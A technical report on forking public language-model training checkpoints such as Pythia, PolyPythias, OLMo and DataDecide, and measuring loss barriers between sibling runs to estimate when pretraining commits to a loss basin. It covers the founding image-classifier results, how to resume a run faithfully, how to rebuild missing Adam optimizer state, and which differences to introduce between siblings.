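# Forking language model training from public checkpoints to find when a run commits to a loss basin

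## What are sibling runs, and what does it mean for training to commit to a basin?

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the long first stage of its development, an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that the model predicts a large body of text better. The starting weights and the order of the text are both random, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights, even when the finished models predict equally well.

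Researchers can test how long chance affects where a training run ends up by copying the run partway through and training the copies separately, each with its own randomness. They then average the weights of two finished copies. If the averaged model performs about as well as the two it came from, the copies have ended in the same region of low loss, and the run had in that sense already committed to that region when it was copied. Work on image classifiers established the method in 2020. Researchers can now try it on language model pretraining using public models with saved intermediate states, though as of December 2026 no published study appears to have completed the whole test on a language model.

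### Training runs and their copies

Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training, is a convenient example. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, or weights. At each training step, the optimizer takes a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens), computes how the prediction error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A full run takes 143,000 steps. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model at a given step) during each run: one at initialization, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps.

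A random seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes every random choice the program draws from it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, at sizes up to 410 million parameters, changing only the seeds. Those seeds control the initial weights and the data order, which is the sequence in which the model sees its training examples. A new seed also changes the examples themselves, because the training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. In this report, training noise means the randomness of ordinary training after initialization. Data order is the main part of this noise, which also includes dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) where a recipe uses it, and small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware.

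The state of a run includes its weights, its optimizer state and its position in the learning-rate schedule. Pythia uses the optimizer Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale each step. These averages are the optimizer state, and without them a run cannot resume exactly where it stopped. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the schedule changes it during training. In Pythia, it rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve.

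The parent run is the original run with its saved checkpoints, and the fork point is the step at which an experimenter copies it. Sibling runs are two or more continuations from the same fork point, and the horizon is the length of their training between the fork and the comparison. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes an example called "late branching", in which several models start from the same partially trained model and continue with different orderings of the training data. The natural comparison for sibling runs is an independent pair, two runs that share a recipe but differ in initial weights and in data order from the first step.

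### The loss barrier

The loss of a language model is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. The loss landscape describes how loss depends on the weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss is the height at that point. Training moves the weights through this landscape towards lower loss.

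Take two finished models with weights A and B. For any number a between 0 and 1, the mixture aA + (1 − a)B is again a set of weights for the same network, and one can load it and measure its loss L. As a runs from 0 to 1, the mixtures trace the straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the largest rise along that line above what the endpoints would lead one to expect:

barrier(A, B) = max over a in [0, 1] of [ L(aA + (1 − a)B) − aL(A) − (1 − a)L(B) ]

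*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari et al., 2021) introduced this form, and recent work such as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) still uses it.

As an invented example, suppose two siblings finish with losses of 2.80 and 2.82 nats per token, and the loss peaks at 3.31 halfway between them. The average of the two final losses is 2.81, so the barrier is 0.50 nats per token. A loss of 2.81 corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 16.6, and the barrier raises this by a factor of *e* to the 0.50, or about 1.65, to 27.4. Averaging the two models' weights would therefore produce a much worse model than either sibling.

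*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), whose experiments founded the method, instead subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, whatever the value of a. Both conventions remain in use, and *BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier with the plain mean. The formulas agree at the midpoint, so the example above gives 0.50 either way, but they can give different barriers when the endpoint losses differ. If one model has a loss of 2.80 and the other 3.00, and the loss changes linearly between them, the interpolated formula gives zero, while the plain mean gives 0.10 because the worse endpoint is 0.10 above the mean. Entezari and colleagues preferred the interpolated formula for this reason. The discrepancy is at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, which matters little for a barrier of 0.50 but can determine whether a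 barrier of 0.01 counts as zero.

The interpolated barrier cannot be negative, since the bracket is zero at both endpoints. If the loss dips below the endpoints along the line, the barrier is zero, just as it is for a flat line, so two models with no barrier between them may have an average that is better than either. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss basin" for a linearly connected region of low loss, and this report also uses "basin" for a region whose points can be joined by straight lines without a barrier. The absence of a barrier does not prove that two models share a smooth, convex bowl, although the word "basin" suggests one, and Kwok and colleagues state that they need extra assumptions to infer it. A barrier does rule out a shared convex bowl, because two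 models in one could have no barrier between them. The definition also depends on straight lines between the weights as they stand. Curved paths of low loss may join models that a straight line does not, and reordering the neurons of one network can remove a barrier.

### Instability analysis and the commitment step

Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to test training itself, a method they called instability analysis. In the terms above, it works as follows.

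1. Train a network from its initial weights to step k.
2. Copy its full state.
3. Train both copies to the end of the schedule, step T, with different samples of training noise.
4. Evaluate the mixtures along the straight line between the two finished networks and compute the barrier.
5. Repeat for many values of k.

At k = T the copies have no training left, so they are identical and the barrier is zero. Every run therefore becomes stable at some point, and the experiment measures when. Finding that this happens only near the end of training would be close to trivial. If the barrier vanishes for an early k, almost all of the run's randomness is still to come, but it doesn't affect which basin the run ends in.

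Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes the analysis as revealing when a training trajectory "commits" to a linearly connected minimum. In this report, the commitment step is the earliest fork point tested at which siblings end without a barrier between them, provided the same is true at every later fork point tested. Later fork points are included because a single barrier-free comparison could be due to chance. A barrier-free pair forked at step 1,000 is weak evidence of commitment if siblings forked at step 4,000 end with a barrier between them. The commitment step also depends on the experiment as well as the run. If siblings forked at step 1,000 show a barrier and those forked at step 2,000 and later do not, the change happened between those two steps, and only more fork points can narrow the range. A stricter threshold or stronger noise can also make the measured commitment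 step later.

The parent run may show no visible change at the step where it commits, even in its loss curve. This is because commitment depends on where training could still go from a given state, which we can see only by training several continuations from that state.

### What the image experiments found

Frankle and colleagues applied the procedure to five image classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the much larger ImageNet. They measured classification error (a language model experiment would measure loss) at 30 evenly spaced points along each line, and averaged over three initializations with three data orders each. They counted a network as stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line. This margin allows for noise and matches the small increases that earlier groups had seen along curved low-error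 paths, but it has no direct equivalent in nats per token.

When the copies started from step 0, four of the five networks had error as high as random guessing somewhere on the line. For those four, sharing initial weights was not enough to bring two runs into the same basin. Error rose by less than one point for the fifth, LeNet, a small network for MNIST. The other four became stable later, all within the first fifth of training.

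| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | 0% | chance level | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

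These figures are for test images, and an epoch is one pass over the training set. On the ImageNet training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point tried. So even in the founding experiment, the commitment step depends on the data used to measure the barrier.

The error columns show that at the commitment step the networks had learned a good deal but were still well short of their final accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks were also still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. Two copies of ResNet-20 forked at step 2,000 finished more than half as far apart as the network travels in a whole run, yet every point on the line between their weights reached full test accuracy. A basin in this sense can therefore be very large. Distance between weights is a poor substitute for measuring the barrier, since in these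 networks the final distance between siblings shrank smoothly as the fork moved later, with no visible change where the barrier disappeared.

Copies forked at step k train for only T − k further steps, so copies from a late fork may also end close together merely because they had less time to move apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every pair of copies for the full T steps after the fork, with the learning-rate schedule reset to its beginning. The results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from the original ones. This is reassuring for those two networks, but the control changed little near their commitment steps, since a fork at 3% removes only 3% of the training time. It would have been more informative for the ImageNet networks, which committed at 16% and 20%, but they did not run it there. The worry is much more serious for a language model experiment with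 a short horizon.

They also interpolated between ResNet-20 siblings at every epoch and found that pairs without a barrier at the end of training had generally had none earlier. But siblings forked at step 1,000 from a VGG-16 with most of its weights pruned first developed a barrier and then lost it by the end of training, so a comparison made halfway would have classed them as uncommitted.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test, calling it parent-child spawning and the siblings "children". In ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, the barrier between children fell close to zero when the fork came two to five epochs into training. This agrees well with the earlier result, since step 2,000 of ResNet-20 is about five epochs. The curves were similar for several other convolutional networks.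 Standard recipes for these networks lower the learning rate sharply in later epochs, which alone might make a run commit to a basin. Fort and colleagues therefore trained parents and children at a constant learning rate for 200 epochs. The barrier still vanished for forks after two or three epochs, so the drops in learning rate cannot explain the effect.

They also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small change in the weights, made to fit one example, alters the network's outputs on others. The kernel changed quickly while forks still ended up separated by loss barriers, then slowed to a steady pace once they no longer did. This correlation doesn't show that either change causes the other, but it does suggest that the network forms its basic features in the early phase, before it commits to a basin.

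Siblings with a zero barrier between them have not necessarily learned the same function. Children in the same basin still disagreed on some test images, though less than children in different basins. Fort and colleagues (2020) report that children forked later agreed more. Frankle and colleagues (2020), however, counted the images that two siblings classified differently and found that, for unpruned networks, the number was roughly the same at nearly every fork point and unrelated to the barrier. The two papers' measures differ, because Fort and colleagues normalize disagreement by the amount expected from two classifiers with independent errors.

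### Why language models need their own test

The plainest difference is how often the training data repeats. The ResNet-20 runs lasted 63,000 steps of 128 images, or about 160 passes over CIFAR-10, and by the commitment step the network had already seen every training image several times. The standard Pythia models read 300 billion tokens from a dataset of 334 billion, less than one full pass. Siblings forked 3% of the way through such a run have yet to see nearly all of their training text, so the data order determines when they first see it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) still describes a single pass as the usual assumption in language model pretraining, but *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a growing reuse of data and cites gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text for Phi-4. The second set of Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated version of the same dataset,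 made about one and a half passes.

Evidence suggests that noise acts differently when training repeats data than when it makes a single pass. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image networks and GPT-2-small, an early language model, with different batch sizes, since smaller batches make each step noisier. Noisier training often led to a different and better end result when data was repeated, which they call a "fork in the road", but not in a single pass. When they reduced the noise partway through a single-pass run, the loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had low noise from the start, shifted in time. They concluded that single-pass runs take noisy steps along one common "golden path".

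The golden path is a claim about losses and functions, and Vyas and colleagues say that in its naive form it fails for weights. It therefore doesn't imply that language model siblings will share a basin from almost any fork point, since two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have a high barrier between them. Their experiments also compared different noise levels, whereas siblings have the same amount of noise but different samples of it. In single-pass training, each batch is new text, so training loss and test loss measure nearly the same thing, and the gap between training and test results that complicated the ImageNet figures should be small.

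The optimizer also differs. Apart from LeNet, the networks in the table used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a simpler method than Adam that does not rescale the step for each weight. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the two optimizers on small networks for MNIST, starting both copies from the same initial weights. For a network with one hidden layer at a high learning rate, the barrier in test error was 0.05 percentage points with SGD and 2.86 with Adam. The gap was much larger in deeper networks: with eight purely linear layers and a moderate learning rate, the barrier was 0.06 points with SGD and 73.8 with Adam. However, a warm-up cut Adam's 2.86 points to 0.23. Language model recipes combine Adam with warm-up, so these results do not settle whether the change of optimizer raises or lowers the barrier. LeNet is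 another reason for caution, because it was trained with Adam and was the only network in the 2020 experiments that was stable from the start.

Altıntaş and colleagues also replaced the hidden layer with other types. Networks with a single attention layer, the component that distinguishes the transformers behind modern language models, lost connectivity at the learning rates that suited simpler layers but kept it at a lower rate. Harder datasets also gave larger barriers. If both findings carried over to language models, they would suggest that those models commit later. But the findings come from tiny classifiers forked at initialization, which differ greatly from a transformer with dozens of layers trained on web text.

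Even if language models commit to a basin the same way image models do, the image experiments don't show whether to expect commitment after the same share of training or the same number of steps. If the share is the same, the ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 results imply that a Pythia run would commit at about step 4,300 or step 28,600, respectively, after 9 or 60 billion tokens. If the number of steps is the same, the CIFAR-10 results imply that it would commit at step 1,000 or 2,000, within the first 1.5% of the run.

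## Which public language models can be forked, and what does a faithful fork require?

If language models behave like the image networks, a Pythia run could commit anywhere between step 1,000 and about step 28,600. To test that range without training a parent run from scratch, an experimenter needs a public model with checkpoints across the range, the training text in its original order, and enough saved state to continue as the original run would have. Most public models include only the final weights. Of the models compared below, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI has the best-documented set of all three.

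### The open suites compared

Besides Pythia and PolyPythias, the main candidates are the OLMo and DataDecide models from the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo models are general-purpose and have open training data. DataDecide is a suite of small models trained on 25 different text collections to find out which small experiments predict the results of larger ones. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a newer candidate, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

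| Suite | Sizes | Tokens per run | Checkpoints | Runs per size | Learning rate | Training text and order | Optimizer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B, later also 14M and 31M | 300B | 154 per run | one standard, one deduplicated | cosine, to 10% of peak | both public | 1B: all 154 steps; other sizes uneven |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 300B | 154 per run | ten seeds, counting the original | as Pythia | both public | not confirmed |
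| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 2–3T | regular, through the run | one main run | decays | text public | not confirmed |
| OLMo 2 | 1B–32B | 4–6T | regular, through the run | one main run | cosine, then a final decay | text public | not confirmed |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T (7B) | none from the earliest phase | one main run | cosine | text public | not confirmed |
| DataDecide | 4M–1B | up to 100B | several per run | three seeds per text collection | decays | text public | not confirmed |
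| K2-Horizon | 0.9B–375B | 5–22T | 36–70 per model, all stages | one main run | constant, except 0.9B (cosine) | text public | not among the listed artifacts |

"Not confirmed" marks a point to check in the developers' current repositories before planning a fork. It does not mean the files are missing.

The larger suites have wide gaps between checkpoints. K2-Horizon's 7B model has 70 checkpoints across all stages of its development. Even if all 70 came from pretraining, they would be more than 300 billion tokens apart on average, which is longer than a whole Pythia run. That spacing might still work if commitment comes after a fixed share of training, since 3% of 22 trillion tokens is 660 billion, but it would be far too wide if commitment comes after a few thousand steps. K2-Horizon's constant learning rate does help, because every continuation trains at the same rate wherever the fork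 falls. The early part of OLMo 3's training can't be forked from the public release. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release has no checkpoints from the phase in which the model begins to prefer correct word forms.

Several smaller collections offer repeated seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes with 600 checkpoints each, and ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 runs that remain private. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) comes with six seeds of a 160M Pythia-style transformer and the same six seeds for two other architectures. Each run has 73 checkpoints but lasts only 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens. The total is 2.1 billion tokens, as many as Pythia is trained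 on in its first 1,000 steps. These runs suit a study of very early forks and are short enough to repeat in full.

### Pythia's checkpoints

The ten early checkpoints of a Pythia run fall at powers of two, from step 1 to step 512. They matter because some changes happen very early in training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues place the first turning point in Pythia's learning of word forms at or before about 100 million tokens, which is around step 48. Checkpoints are sparser where the CIFAR-10 results would put the commitment step, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

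In *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) partly fill this gap by retraining the 160M model for 10,000 steps and saving it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. However, these checkpoints come from a new run, so forking them is not the same as forking the original. At step 1,000, the new run's loss on held-out text differed by 0.287 from that of EleutherAI's deduplicated 160M model, though the difference never exceeded 0.056 from step 2,000 onward.

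All the original sizes read the same batches in the same order, so an experimenter can fork a small and a large model at the same step, after they have seen the same text. But the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*. Since the learning rate affected connectivity in the small networks that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, a later commitment step at one size could come from the learning rate rather than the size. The two largest models also used a different initialization from the rest, according to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), an independent audit of the release. The 14M model has only 1.2 million parameters outside its embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and vectors, according to the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. More than nine tenths of its weights are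 therefore in those tables, so we may learn little about deep transformers from a barrier measured in it.

File names have also caused mistakes. The audit found that until late February 2026, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated text. Those names now belong to models trained on the standard text. A superseded version of the suite also remains online, and for three of its sizes the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from optimizer step 500, because those runs used batches twice as large. Recording the exact commit of every file is safest, since the model stored under a repository name can change.

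### What ten seeds show about ordinary variation

PolyPythias provides ten complete runs at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Any two runs of the same size are independent, so these pairs serve as the baseline for siblings.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement between each seed and seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. They attribute the early peak to all the models initially defaulting to the same wrong answers. In support, they report that each model's agreement with its own final answers was still only about 0.5 at step 1,000 and rose again after step 10,000. High agreement between siblings early in training would therefore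 be poor evidence that they share a basin. Late in training, 0.5 is a reasonable baseline that agreement between siblings should exceed.

The 14M and 31M results need a correction. The audit found that the published seed 0 evaluations at these sizes came from models trained on deduplicated text, while seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard text. The agreement score compares each seed with seed 0, so at these two sizes it reflects a difference in training data as well as in seed. The three larger sizes do not have this problem.

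The runs also pass through similar phases. Performance and the linguistic information in the models' internal representations start to rise around step 1,000, and most of the representation measures level off around step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase. They are inconsistent about which phase contains most of the learning, but it is probably the initial one, since the accuracy they measured fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M.

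They also looked for phases in the weights. For each checkpoint they computed summary statistics, such as the average size of the weights and the spread of their singular values, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. With five states, the 160M runs changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with little variation between seeds. Nobody has shown that any of these changes coincides with commitment. Forks could test whether they do, particularly the change at step 2,000, which is also the step at which ResNet-20 became stable.

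Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weights left the usual sequence of states long before their scores suffered, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the poor result reliably. These runs are unsuitable parents for an experiment looking for a typical commitment step, but they could help explain the spikes. Nobody seems to have tried forking one shortly before its spike and continuing it on different text. If the forks also spike, the fault was already in the model's state, and if they do not, the particular batches probably mattered.

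### Siblings that already exist

Two runs that start from the same weights but train on different data are siblings forked at step 0. Anyone can measure the loss barrier between them from the published weights, without further training.

PolyPythias appears to offer such runs. According to the card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three extra "data-seed" runs at 160M change only the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs change only the initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked this by comparing the models' checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 with those of the original Pythia-160M. The data-seed runs do start from the original's weights, but so do the weight-seed runs, which also read the same data in the same order. The weight-seed runs are therefore repetitions of Pythia-160M with some small disturbance, though by step 143,000 they had moved about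 as far from the original as the data-seed runs had.

This labelling error affects the interpretation of at least one other result. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the extra models as labelled to compare how initialization and data order affect the contribution of different kinds of text during training. The researchers concluded that data order may matter somewhat more. But if the weight-seed runs share their initial weights, they were comparing a change of data order with almost no change, and the result is not evidence about the effect of initialization.

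The error happens to help with the forking question, because it leaves seven public runs that start from the same initial weights: the original, three data-seed runs and three weight-seed runs. They form 21 pairs. In six pairs, both models saw the same data in the same order, so only small disturbances can have separated them. The other 15 pairs include at least one data-seed run, and these are the step-0 siblings with different data orders. Three of them pair two data-seed runs, and an experimenter should first check that those runs' orders differ from each other. Every run has 154 checkpoints, so an experimenter could also follow the barrier between each pair from the first step to the last.

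These measurements should come before any forking at this size, because they could make much of it unnecessary. If none of the 15 pairs has a barrier at the end of training, Pythia-160M is stable from initialization, like LeNet. A barrier would put it with the other four image networks, and finding the commitment step would then require forking from later checkpoints. The six same-data pairs are a stricter test, because a barrier there would mean that even a tiny disturbance at the start can send a run to a different basin.

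As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured these barriers, although two come close. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a barrier that stays low for Pythia up to 6.9B and a much higher one for OLMo-7B. The 6.9B result cannot have come from the extra 160M runs, and its meaning depends on whether the paired models shared initial weights. If they did, the pair amounts to siblings forked at step 0; otherwise, the low barrier is far more surprising. Comparing step-0 files would settle this for any two Pythia models, including the standard and deduplicated versions of each size. If those versions do share initial weights, they would provide step-0 siblings up to 12B, though their training text would differ in content as well as order.

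The other near case is *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), which trained twins from the same seed that stayed bit-identical for 199 steps, then gave one twin a single different example and later measured the barrier between them. It also showed why comparisons are cleaner when siblings share initial weights and so begin with every unit in the same place. Between runs with different seeds, each layer as a whole represented text similarly, with a similarity score of 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1, but the activations of individual units at matching positions had almost no correlation. Different seeds had put similar features in different places, so averaging weights position by position mixes unrelated units.

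One more pair comes from the original Pythia project. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues resumed models from a checkpoint and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text for 7% of the run. The altered 70M model is public. It forked from its unaltered counterpart late in training, and their training text differed only in pronouns. Interpolating between the two would be a good way to test an interpolation script because it needs little compute, and a large barrier would suggest either a bug or very unexpected model behavior.

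### Resuming a run faithfully

Later forks need training, which has to resume from the parent's actual state. If the resume is faithful, a copy that continues training on the parent's own data should do what the parent did. Any difference between sibling forks then comes from what the experimenter changed.

**Weights.** Most Pythia downloads are meant for running the model and store each weight as a 16-bit number, whereas mixed-precision training usually keeps a 32-bit master copy. Rounding a weight of 0.02 to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.000008, which is less than a typical optimizer step for the 160M model even at the end of the run, when steps are smallest. Both siblings start from the same rounded weights, so the rounding shifts the fork point very slightly but does not make them diverge.

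EleutherAI has released optimizer state for Pythia models in separate files, in the format of its training library, GPT-NeoX. *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists Adam's running averages and the training configuration at all 154 steps for the 1B model. Contrary to older documentation, the audit found many such files for other sizes too, and the ones it sampled also held the schedule position and random number generator states. Coverage and naming were inconsistent, so an experimenter should download and open the files for the chosen steps before settling on a design.

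Training software often starts a new learning-rate schedule when it loads a model, instead of resuming the parent's schedule where it left off, and this can substantially change the experiment. Pythia's learning rate is still about 91% of its peak a fifth of the way through the run, but it has fallen to about 29% by step 100,000. Restarting there at the peak rate would multiply the learning rate by roughly 3.5. At step 1,000 the parent was still in its warm-up, so a fork that begins at the full rate skips part of it.

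Frankle and colleagues reset the schedule in one of their controls and saw no effect in two image networks. That is weak evidence for language models, where the schedule seems to change the shape of the loss landscape around the weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60M-parameter models with final decays of different lengths. Models with a short decay kept more of their original ability after fine-tuning, which fits their view that longer decays leave a model in a more sharply curved region. If so, siblings on the wrong schedule could have a different barrier for reasons unrelated to when the parent committed. Watts and colleagues also show that continuing public checkpoints is practical at a useful scale. They took a 1B-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with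 each of two optimizers.

**Data position.** The resumed run must begin at the batch after the fork. If the loader restarts from the beginning of the dataset, it will repeat text the model has already been trained on. For PolyPythias, EleutherAI provides an index file for each of seeds 0 to 9, with instructions for rebuilding the order. The data-seed runs are an exception because their actual data orders do not match those of seeds 1 to 3. They are still useful for measuring barriers, but nobody can resume them exactly until someone identifies their data.

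Shuffling the parent's unread sequences gives a sibling the same examples that the parent went on to see, in a new order. Switching the sibling to another seed's index file would also change how the documents are packed, putting different ones side by side and cutting them at different points. It would also repeat some text from before the fork. A parent forked after a fifth of its run has read 60 billion of the 334 billion tokens available, so about 18% of what the sibling reads next would be repeated.

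**Precision and code.** Every Pythia size except 1B was trained in 16-bit floating point (fp16), according to the project's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The 1B model had a loss spike late in training that the team could not fix in fp16, so they trained it in bf16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. Resuming the 1B model in fp16 would bring back that problem. Runs in fp16 also use a scaling factor to stop small gradients from vanishing, and a complete resume restores it. Van der Wal and colleagues used version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, which preserves the original Pythia setup. Later versions may order or round operations differently.

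Even with all these pieces, exact continuation is unproven, according to the audit, until somebody replays a single step and matches the parent's loss and resulting state. The released checkpoints also allow a longer check. An experimenter can resume from step 1,000 on the parent's own data, stop at step 2,000 and compare the result with the released step 2,000 checkpoint. A perfect match is unlikely on different hardware, and the weight-seed runs show how far repetitions can drift over a full run. A second resume from the same files gives a baseline for judging the mismatch. If the two resumes are about as far from each other as each is from the parent, the restored state is probably complete. If they are close to each other but both far from the parent, something is missing.

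### When the optimizer state is missing

For PolyPythias and many other models, an experimenter may have only the weights. How much this matters depends on how Adam updates its two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then corrects both averages for starting at zero and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Common settings for language models are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

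In an established run, most of a weight's gradient is noise that changes sign from batch to batch. This noise largely cancels in m, the running average of the gradient, but not in v, the running average of its square. If the gradient were pure noise, the typical size of m/√v would be √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23, so a weight would usually move by about a quarter of the learning rate. After a reset, the averages contain only one gradient. Bias correction then makes m equal to that gradient and √v equal to its size, so every weight with a nonzero gradient, however small, moves by the full learning rate, more than four times its usual step.

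This is especially bad for a forking experiment. If siblings read different batches from the first step, each gets an oversized push in its own direction. The push adds to the training noise that the experiment is meant to measure, and it is largest early in the run, when the learning rate is high. It would probably create a barrier that ordinary training would not have produced, making the commitment step look later than it is.

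The damage should be avoidable, because after 100 steps with these settings, less than 1% of either of Adam's averages comes from before the reset. A short re-warming run can therefore rebuild the state before the fork. The usual method is to raise the learning rate gradually from near zero while the averages fill. Pythia's data order is public, so the experimenter can use a neater method, which is to hold the weights fixed and update only the averages, using the last 100 batches before the checkpoint. Those batches produced most of the missing state. The gradients will not be identical, since the parent's weights were changing during those steps, but 100 steps is a small part of a run. With either method, the experimenter should rebuild the state once and then copy it, so that all siblings start from the same averages.

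Nobody appears to have published a test of this substitute for barrier measurements. Pythia makes one possible, because some of its checkpoints have the true optimizer state to compare against:

1. Choose a checkpoint with public optimizer files. The 1B model has them at every step, and the audit gives a 70M checkpoint at step 1,000 as an example of a cheaper choice.
2. Continue it on the parent's data from the true state, and again from the rebuilt state.
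3. Measure the loss of both continuations and the barrier between them.
4. Fork a pair of siblings from the true state and another pair from the rebuilt state, using the same two data orders for each pair.
5. Compare the barriers of the two pairs, and repeat at an early and a late fork point.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most because the loss curve could return to normal within a few hundred steps even if the rebuilt state had moved the run towards a different basin. If the two pairs have similar barriers at both fork points, the substitute is good enough for PolyPythias, where ten parents per size would show whether the commitment step varies between runs. If the rebuilt pair has a higher barrier, forks without optimizer files can only give an upper limit on the commitment step, and the experiment should use only the Pythia checkpoints that have those files.

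## What should differ between siblings: the data order, a small perturbation or hardware noise?

Two copies of a checkpoint stay bit-for-bit identical if they start with the same optimizer state, train on the same batches and use deterministic arithmetic, so the barrier between them is zero wherever the run is forked. A forking experiment therefore has to make the siblings differ, and the choice of difference determines what a barrier means. Frankle and colleagues varied all the ordinary training noise at once, but weaker and stronger treatments are also possible.

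| Treatment | What the siblings still share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware noise alone | starting state, text and data order | Would repeating the run lead to the same basin? |
| One small change to the weights | optimizer state, text, data order and exact arithmetic | How large a disturbance leaves the basin unchanged? |
| A new order of the same text | starting state and the set of examples | Does the remaining randomness of ordinary training still affect the basin? |
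| Different text | starting state only | Does the basin depend on what the model reads next? |

A new data order is the natural treatment for measuring the commitment step, because that step is defined relative to ordinary training noise. Small perturbations and hardware noise help explain the result. If a weak treatment produces a barrier between siblings, a stronger one very likely will too, but a stronger treatment may also separate siblings that a weak one does not.

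### Hardware noise alone

A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Each addition rounds its result, so the same program with the same seed can compute slightly different gradients.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much hardware noise can change a language model. They retrained a 1B DataDecide model twice from its original seed, for the full 69,369 steps. The seed fixes the initial weights and the data order, so the two reruns are siblings forked at step 0 that differ only in hardware noise. The reruns also differ from the released model in GPU type and software versions.

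In a separate 100-step test, almost every weight tensor differed between runs after the first step. The overall difference grew from about 0.00025% of the length of the weight vector after that step to about 2% by step 100. Runs on two machines with the same GPU model separated at nearly the same rate as runs on one machine, so siblings can probably train on separate machines. By the end of full training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the released model as two models with different seeds are from each other. The mislabelled weight-seed runs of Pythia-160M drifted from the original in much the same way.

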